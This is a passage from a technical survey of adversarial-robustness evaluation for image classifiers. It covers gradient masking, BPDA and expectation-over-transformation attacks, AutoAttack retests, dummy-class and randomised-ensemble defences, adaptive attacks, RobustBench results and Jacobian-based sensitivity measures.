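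|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the CW and DLR losses are weaker than plain cross-entropy. MIFPE is the only loss that does well on all four networks.

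Yu and Xu attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the network from Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradients do vanish. But the logit gaps in the TRADES network stay below about 10, so its gradients do not reach zero. Yu and Xu suggest that rounding errors are responsible there, and that these errors do the most harm when an image is close to changing class. They show that on images where PGD with cross-entropy fails, the margin quickly approaches zero and then stays just above it, whereas with MIFPE it passes smoothly below zero.

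But another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Rounding errors are roughly half a billion times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, yet switching to 64-bit left the TRADES network's PGD accuracy almost unchanged. The rescaling may instead help by changing how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. Suppose the logits are 0.4 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Cross-entropy then weights "dog" only 1.35 times as heavily as "truck", so much of the gradient goes toward raising "truck", which is far from overtaking "cat". MIFPE rescales the logits to 4, 3 and 0, which raises the ratio to 20. This would fit the hypersphere network, whose gaps are all below 1 and whose measured accuracy is 7.6 points higher with cross-entropy than with MIFPE.

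Yu and Xu chose the rescaled gap of 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a new value before every step, the one that makes the gradient largest relative to a worst-case rounding error. For an image the network still classifies correctly, this means maximising t(1 − p), where t is the rescaled gap and p is the probability of the top class after rescaling. With two classes the best value is about 1.28, so 1 was already close, and the measured gains are correspondingly small. On the largest CIFAR-10 network they tested, accuracy under attack was 64.72% with the new version and 64.78% with the old one. On both ImageNet networks, the new version was slightly weaker.

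### Components without usable gradients

Some defences add a component, in front of the classifier or inside it, that ordinary backpropagation cannot handle. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. In the forms they describe, gradients are missing or wrong, vary at random, or vanish or explode in very deep computations.

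Thermometer encoding produces missing gradients. It replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but raising it past 0.7 flips a digit. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colour levels cause the same problem.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack sends the image through the real component when it computes the network's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when it works backwards to find the gradient. Many defences clean up the image with a component g whose output looks much like its input. For these, the simplest approximation is to pretend on the backward pass that g does nothing:

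∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Here f is the classifier that follows the component. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual slope. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still makes progress. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

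Defences with random components need a different treatment. They might resize each image at random before classifying it, or switch off randomly chosen neurons. The gradient from a single run then applies to one random version of the network, and a change that fools this version may not fool the next. Expectation over Transformation therefore averages the gradient over several runs at every step. This average estimates the gradient of the network's average output, which is what the attacker wants to change. Random variation in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten runs reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. Athalye and colleagues found ten runs sufficient against a defence that switches off neurons, and Croce and Hein use 20 in Auto-PGD.

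An attack on a randomised defence has to draw new random versions of the image at each step. One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations and thought that covering many more would be computationally impossible. That attack found changes that worked for the fixed set but not for the other combinations. Sampling new combinations at each step avoids this problem without having to list them all.

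Randomness also makes success harder to define. If a network's answer can vary between runs on the same input, an attacker could run it repeatedly and count a single mistake as a success. For some defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Croce and Hein averaged the accuracy over five runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, for example to pull a suspicious image back towards images that resemble the training data. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives from all the rounds together. Over 100 rounds, the gradient shrinks to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of its original size if each round halves it, and grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ if each round doubles it. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass. The attacker can also write the image as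 x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and search over z without differentiating through the loop.

These problems can occur together. One defence rebuilds images from randomly chosen patches, which is both random and impossible to differentiate, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it by combining BPDA with averaging.

### A differentiable front end that masks gradients

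Masking can also occur in a network with no random or non-differentiable parts and no very deep loop. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) puts a small denoising network, DnCNN, in front of an ordinary classifier. DnCNN consists of convolutional layers and a skip connection that combines the original image x with their output, so the front end can be written as x + r(x), where r(x) is the correction that the layers compute. Designers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow through a network.

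Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier's weights and adversarially trained only the front end. They used a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, which makes each weight update extremely small, and trained for at most one epoch, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically takes dozens. The resulting front end barely changes the image, so the combined network keeps the classifier's clean accuracy. The method worked every time they tried it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several types of classifier.

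The following results are for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The 99% confidence intervals extend up to 5 points either way. FAB is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
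| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| Auto-PGD and FAB | not run | 75% |
| Square | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with estimated gradients, 10 steps | 3% | 5% |
| PGD with BPDA, 10 steps and 5 restarts | not run | 0% |

The front end has almost no effect on attacks that don't use its gradient. The "estimated gradients" attack, which nudges groups of pixels up and down and measures how the loss changes, works nearly as well as it does on the classifier alone. The BPDA attack ignores the front end when it computes gradients, and it succeeds on every image.

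Boytsov and colleagues checked whether numerical problems could be responsible. They traced the gradients during PGD on networks with a larger classifier, a ResNet-152, and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10–30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, so the gradients had not vanished. But the gradients were more spread out than in ordinary networks, with extreme values larger or smaller by a factor of 10 to 100.

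This establishes that the gradients mislead the attack, but Boytsov and colleagues do not explain how. One possibility is that the correction r is tiny but changes very rapidly. Consider a front end that turns a single colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, into

x + 0.001 sin(10,000x).

The correction is never larger than 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale. But the slope is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11. It has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, and PGD would go the wrong way there. An attack that moved x by 0.01 in each direction and compared the results would estimate a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and BPDA would use a slope of 1. A correction of this kind would explain the pattern in the table and the extreme gradient values, although nobody has shown that the trained front ends behave like this.

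The training method may encourage such behaviour. The front end is trained on adversarial examples that PGD finds by following gradients through the front end itself. Its weight updates are so small that it can hardly learn to remove the perturbations, but it can reduce the training loss by giving PGD unhelpful gradients. This resembles what happens to FGSM in catastrophic overfitting.

### Signs of masking

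Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious of a gradient attack. The easiest to check for is a black-box attack that breaks more images than a white-box one. The white-box attack should do at least as well because it has access to everything the black-box attack uses. In the ResNet-18 results above, Square leaves 1% accuracy and PGD leaves 88%. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed a similar warning sign, though its designers did not recognise it. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy on an adversarially trained version, but adversarial examples made for a different network left only 67%. Without masking, the white-box attack normally leaves lower accuracy. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with no front end, Boytsov and colleagues measured 53% accuracy under PGD with true gradients and 62% with estimated ones.

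Accuracy that stays above zero at an unlimited budget is another clear sign that PGD is missing adversarial examples. If every colour value can change over its full range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The network has to give all of these squares the same label, so it can be right on at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten equally large classes. The attacker can bring accuracy to zero by replacing each image with one from another class that the network classifies correctly. The networks with front ends kept some accuracy under PGD at this budget, which showed that the attack was missing adversarial examples.

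Every change allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a much larger budget should let the attack fool the model on clearly more images. If accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples. It is also suspicious if FGSM beats PGD, or if 100,000 or more random points within the budget include adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

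A tester can also check for a saturated softmax by counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero, or by dividing the logits by a constant and running the attack again. The division does not change the network's decisions, so if the accuracy under attack changes substantially, at least one of the two accuracy figures is wrong.

These signs all show that an attack is failing, but the cause may be an ordinary testing mistake rather than a masked gradient. Even when masking is found, accuracy under a black-box attack may overstate the network's true robustness. Boytsov and colleagues also attached a front end to a classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. Gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy and adding Square reduced this to 41.0%, but adversarial examples made for the classifier without the front end left only 15.2%. Square becomes weaker still when each query goes to one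 of several such networks chosen at random.

A model can also mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that passing the checklist does not rule out masking.

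## What happened when published defences were tested with stronger attacks

Each of the problems above defeats only some attacks. A saturated softmax stops PGD with the cross-entropy loss but not with the DLR loss, and a front end that masks gradients hardly affects an attack that uses only the network's outputs. A tester who doesn't know which problem a new defence has can run several different attacks and combine the results. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to do this automatically and used it to retest dozens of published defences.

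### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs the following attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune:

- APGD-CE is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. It runs once for 100 steps and accepts any wrong class.
- Targeted APGD-DLR is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
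- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that turns the image into one of nine wrong classes, again with 100 steps for each. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It makes up to 5,000 queries and never uses a gradient.

At each step, FAB treats the border between the correct class and the target class as flat. Suppose the correct logit exceeds the target logit by m, and the absolute values in the gradient of this difference with respect to the colour values add up to S. If the border were flat, the smallest l-infinity change that reaches it would be m/S, ignoring the limits of the colour range. For example, if m is 2 and S is 100, the change is 0.02, or about 5/255. The real border is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation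 from each new point.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly, attack A breaks images 1 to 5, and attack B breaks images 4 to 8. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, so the lower of the two scores is also 50%. But only images 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%.

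The software runs the attacks in order and skips images that an earlier attack has broken. In their instructions for RobustBench, Croce and colleagues show a short run on 50 CIFAR-10 images with only the two versions of Auto-PGD. The network classified 46 images correctly before the attacks. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of these, and the DLR attack broke one of the remaining 27, which left a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

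An image that withstands all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, compared with 20 steps in a typical PGD test. On many networks, most of this computation barely changes the measured accuracy. For one adversarially trained network in the retest, accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD-DLR alone and 59.53% under all four attacks together, a difference of one image in 10,000. However, a tester can't tell in advance which networks need the additional attacks.

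### The 2020 retest

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same image. They used the original weights where they could get them and otherwise retrained the networks with the original code. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the networks. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

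The table below shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs on PGD examples, and Wong and colleagues trained theirs on FGSM examples with a random start. The others are from Qin and colleagues (2019), Zhang and Xu (2020), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Clean | Published | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
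|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues | 83.34% | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
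| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

Only the network from Qin and colleagues had a published robust accuracy that was not too high. They had tested it with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of their result with far less computation.

The published PGD figures for plain adversarial training were nearly right, about 3 points too high for the networks from Mądry and colleagues and Wong and colleagues. An error of this size can change which of two similar methods looks better, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether adversarial training works. But AutoAttack cut the published figure for Zhang and Xu's network almost in half. That network had appeared 22 points more robust than the one from Mądry and colleagues, but under AutoAttack it was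 8 points less robust.

The DLR loss exposed the problem in Zhang and Xu's network, which better step sizes alone would not have done. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left the network with 71.40% accuracy, which is higher than the published figure. The loss also mattered for the network from Pang and colleagues, where accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and zero with DLR.

Every attack in the set did badly on some network. FAB failed to fool the network from Xiao and colleagues on any image, whereas Square, usually the weakest of the four on CIFAR-10, was the strongest attack on it. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best one on the same network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for targeted APGD-DLR. Used alone, targeted APGD-DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported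 for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 21 for APGD-CE.

In the main results, robust accuracy under AutoAttack's combined attacks is never more than 2.2 percentage points below robust accuracy under the best single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds therefore made fairly little difference on these networks. AutoAttack helped mostly because testers did not have to guess which attack would work.

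The share of overestimates may not be the same for all defences, because Croce and Hein could test only networks that they could obtain or retrain, and some researchers did not reply to their requests. Some of the original papers measured accuracy on only part of the test set. The choice of images may therefore explain a small part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain drops of 30 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

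### Randomised ensembles that defeat AutoAttack

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. One network's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. These results suggested that AutoAttack could evaluate randomised defences, but Boytsov and colleagues later found a simple one whose robustness it greatly overestimates.

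Another defence puts a gradient-masking front end of the kind described earlier on each of three classifiers and sends every query to one of the three at random. The table adds results for three ResNet-18 classifiers to the earlier CIFAR-10 results for one classifier. BPDA again bypasses the front ends.

| Model | PGD | Square | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0% | 1% | not run |
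| One classifier with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three classifiers at random | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Three classifiers with front ends at random | 89% | 74% | 3% |

A model with both the front end and the random choice withstands PGD and Square. With only the front end, it still fails against Square, and the random choice alone doesn't stop PGD. Square probably fails against the random choice because it keeps a change only if the loss moves in the right direction, and the losses it compares may come from two different classifiers. PGD succeeds on the ensemble without front ends because the three classifiers share the same design, and the changes it finds work on all of them.

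AutoAttack's version for randomised networks contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added the Square attack to it, and the ResNet-18 ensemble still had 70% accuracy against the combination. The following table compares their best ensembles with the best RobustBench entries at the time. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Ensemble under AutoAttack | Ensemble under BPDA | Best RobustBench entry |
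|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74 ± 5% | 5 ± 2% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 ± 7% | 3 ± 1% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 63 ± 9% | 0% | 59.6% |

The ranges are 99% confidence intervals. They are wide because the samples contained only 500 images, or 200 for ImageNet, but they are still far too narrow to explain the gap between the two attacks. By AutoAttack's figures, networks with almost no robustness would have matched or beaten the world's best defences.

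The gap was larger still when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. The ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but only 18.2% on adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had generated against the classifiers without their front ends. Unlike the ensembles in the table, this one has some real robustness, though 18.2% is again only an upper bound.

Randomness alone did not cause these failures, because AutoAttack worked well despite the randomness when the gradients were usable. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three adversarially trained classifiers with different designs and no front ends. Under ordinary PGD, these ensembles kept 64–67% accuracy, since a change that fooled one classifier often failed to fool another. AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 29–47%, slightly below the individual classifiers' average under PGD.

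A tester can also randomise a network by accident. Some networks contain dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and stays on during testing if the programmer forgets to change the network to its test setting. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss.

### Dummy classes

A network can also defeat AutoAttack without randomness. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that adds a dummy class for each real one, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. Training teaches the network to label clean pictures of cats "cat" and adversarially changed ones "dummy cat". When the network is used, the software converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct.

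Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack lowers the "cat" logit, and the training has made "dummy cat" the easiest class to raise. The logits might become 1, 5 and 2. This achieves the attack's objective, but the final answer is still "cat" because "dummy cat" counts as "cat". The answer is wrong only if the "dog" logit exceeds both of the others.

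Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed a loss that lowers both safe logits together. For correct class y and its dummy class d, the attack maximises

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(d), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_d))).

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the given label, computed from logits rescaled as in the MIFPE loss. The weight α directs the attack at whichever safe logit is higher. With c = 2, close to the best value that Yu and colleagues found for one of the networks, α is 0.998 at the start of the example. It falls to 0.5 when the two logits are equal and approaches 0 as the dummy logit rises above the other.

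DAWA was tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on networks that combine dummy classes with adversarial training. The training was either the standard kind with PGD or one of two variants, MART and Consistency. The targeted version of DAWA combines an untargeted run with runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

| Training, with dummy classes | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | Targeted DAWA, 1,000 steps |
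|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 29.56% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

The headline fall from 58.61% to 29.52% is for the network in the first row under the longer, targeted attack. The 100-step attack accounts for most of the fall, so the new objective mattered much more than the extra computation. DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result on this network after only three steps. It also reversed the ranking of the three CIFAR-10 networks, with the MART network moving from weakest under AutoAttack to strongest under DAWA.

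Dummy classes had seemed to offer both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The first network's robust accuracy of 29.52% is well below that of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the opening section, which kept 46.34% under AutoAttack.

The preprint has some inconsistencies. An early chart gives 56.80% for AutoAttack, 35.60% for DAWA and 26.42% for the targeted version on what appears to be the same network, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why these figures differ from the main results. They also write that AutoAttack reports a success when an image is classified into the dummy class. Counting those images as successes would lower the measured robust accuracy, so the high scores make sense only if the final count uses the label after conversion. Both sets of figures still show a drop of at least 21 points from AutoAttack to the 100-step attack.

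### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found all of them substantially less robust than claimed (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017. Nearly all did by 2020, but their attacks were often too weak, in many cases because researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence.

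Some evaluations failed because their attacks were poorly tuned. One defence trained several networks to give diverse predictions, and its designers tested it with PGD and similar attacks using only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. These changes required no special knowledge of the defence. A different gradient attack then made the defence misclassify the remaining images.

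Other attacks needed a better loss function. The network from Pang and colleagues that withstood APGD-CE was trained to place each image near a fixed target point for its class, and it classifies an image by the nearest target. The training loss was the squared distance to the target, so Tramèr and colleagues used that distance as the loss for their attack and reduced the network's accuracy to below 0.5%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero without being adapted to the network, because the DLR loss happened to work.

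Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If a loss is inconsistent, even a perfect search for its highest value can end at an image that the network still classifies correctly. The ordinary losses are inconsistent for dummy-class networks because moving an image from "cat" to "dummy cat" increases the loss without causing an error, and more steps or restarts don't fix this.

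An attack on a defence that detects and rejects suspicious images has to fool both the classifier and the detector. One such defence adds random noise to the image and checks whether the logits change unusually. It can catch adversarial examples found by PGD, whose logits often change too little, and those found by other attacks, whose logits change too much. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. This reduced accuracy to 17% on CIFAR-10, and averaging over the random noise reduced it to zero.

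A complicated attack can be weaker than a simple one. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and its designers tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and fooled only that class's detector. This simpler attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can make the network less robust. Xiao and colleagues used an activation function called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use for finding adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly changed copies of the image and ran PGD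 for 100 steps. On an adversarially trained network with this activation, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. A network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples if the attack used in training can't find them.

AutoAttack had reduced the corresponding network's accuracy to 18.50%. Square, the most effective of AutoAttack's component attacks on that network, makes 5,000 queries per image, whereas the smoothed attack needs about two million if it draws new copies at every step. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four defences both groups tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

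Some of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept part of their accuracy. One that mixes each image with random others fell from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the adversarially trained network it was built on. Another, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15%. The attack did no better when Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction, which suggests that the network had learned some robustness. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate the failure rate for all published defences. The designers of twelve confirmed that the new results were accurate, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

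Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can replace adaptive attacks, because for any given attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. The dummy-class networks and the randomised ensembles fit this argument, and both appeared after AutoAttack had become a standard test. However, an adaptive attack depends on its designers' skill and effort. The people who build a defence usually also design the attacks in its paper, and they have little to gain from breaking it.

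### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

One of the thirteen defences was published even though its paper contained a warning sign of a weak attack. The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, as described earlier, which limits accuracy to 10% when there are ten classes of equal size.

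In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that plants adversarial examples in a network and checks whether the attack finds them. It works as follows for each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed range around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all these points through the defended network up to its last layer and record the values there.
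3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unmodified image.

The modified network puts the original image in one class and the edge points in the other. Every edge point is therefore an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and a strong enough attack should find one. The rest of the network stays the same, including any parts that might interfere with gradients. An attack passes the test if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

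The test also needs to be suitably difficult. Zimmermann and colleagues measure difficulty by trying about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing usually finds an adversarial example, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. Testers can add inner points to make the test harder or edge points to make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that the attack still does much better than guessing.

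Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the regular version by luck, so in the inverted version it has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Two of these defences had not been broken before. For the first, from Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from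 60.15% to at most 1%. The second was a detector whose designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack used the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the network had already misclassified an image, the attack pushed it away from the wrong answer and sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted problem can't reveal this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

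Improved attacks broke four defences but still failed the test. An attack that fails the test is therefore probably too weak to give a reliable robustness figure, even if that figure is already low. For two of these defences, the improved attacks came from AutoAttack, so a stronger attack may exist for them too.

All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the results show how often the test detects a weak evaluation but not how often it wrongly rejects a sound one. The planted examples may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, and encourage researchers with unusual defences to design their own versions of the test.

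### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, no randomness, and no optimisation loop inside the network. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that AutoAttack is mostly accurate for defences that follow them.

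The rules exclude the randomised ensembles, but some networks that seem more robust than they are still meet them. Boytsov and colleagues added a front end to a classifier that they had adversarially trained at 8/255. The combined network is deterministic and has neither zero gradients nor a loop. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 60.8%, while adversarial examples made for the classifier alone reduced it to 43.6%. Dummy-class networks also appear to satisfy all three rules. For such cases, Croce and colleagues welcome adaptive attacks by outsiders, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness, and they aim to show the lowest known accuracy for each network.

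In the list that accompanied the RobustBench software in May 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A 2019 network in the same list had 59.53% robust accuracy, and an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leading network's clean accuracy was only about one percentage point below the ordinarily trained network's, a much smaller loss than in early adversarially trained networks.

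Part of the top network's lead comes from its size. It is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers that are 16 times the standard width. The best score for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 is 67.73%, and for an 18-layer network it is 58.50%. The list ranks networks separately for l2 changes of up to 0.5, where the leader reaches 84.97%, but this is not comparable with the l-infinity scores. Attacks within the budget still make the l-infinity leader misclassify about 21% of the images that it classifies correctly when they are unmodified.

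## What Jacobian-based measures capture and what they miss

Jacobian-based measures use a network's derivatives to estimate how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, without searching for errors as an attack does. Some of them convert this estimate into a distance to the nearest error.

### The Jacobian and its norms

The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. If the outputs are the logits z, the entry for class c and input i is

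J_ci = ∂z_c / ∂xᵢ.

Each row is the gradient of one logit. A CIFAR-10 network has a Jacobian with 10 rows and 3,072 columns, and a network for 224-pixel ImageNet crops has one with about 150 million entries. For a small change δ in the input, the first-order estimate of the new logits is

z_c(x + δ) ≈ z_c(x) + Σ J_ci δᵢ,

where the sum runs over all inputs. If the network is smooth, the error of this estimate shrinks with the square of the change, so halving δ makes the error about four times smaller.

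Suppose a model has two inputs and two classes, and its Jacobian has the row (3, 0) for "cat" and the row (0, 4) for "dog". Raising both inputs by 0.1 raises the "cat" logit by 0.3 and the "dog" logit by 0.4.

Two norms each summarise the matrix in a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. The spectral norm is the largest l2 change in the output per unit of l2 change in the input. Here it is 4, which the model reaches when only the second input changes.

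The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian measures average sensitivity. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if each input coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with a small variance s², the expected squared change in the output is about s² times the squared Frobenius norm. The spectral norm measures the worst case over all directions. The two norms differ by at most a factor of √10 in a ten-class network, but on CIFAR-10 a change in the worst direction moves the logits 17 to 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same l2 size.

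Neither norm shows whether the predicted class changes. If both rows in the example were (3, 4), the Frobenius norm would rise to 7.1, but to first order every input change would move the two logits by the same amount, so the predicted class would never change.

### From a slope to a distance

The decision depends on the margin between the correct class y and another class k. Near the image, the margin changes by about the dot product of δ with the gradient ∇z_y − ∇z_k. The shortest l2 change that brings it to zero points directly against this gradient, and its length is

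d ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂.

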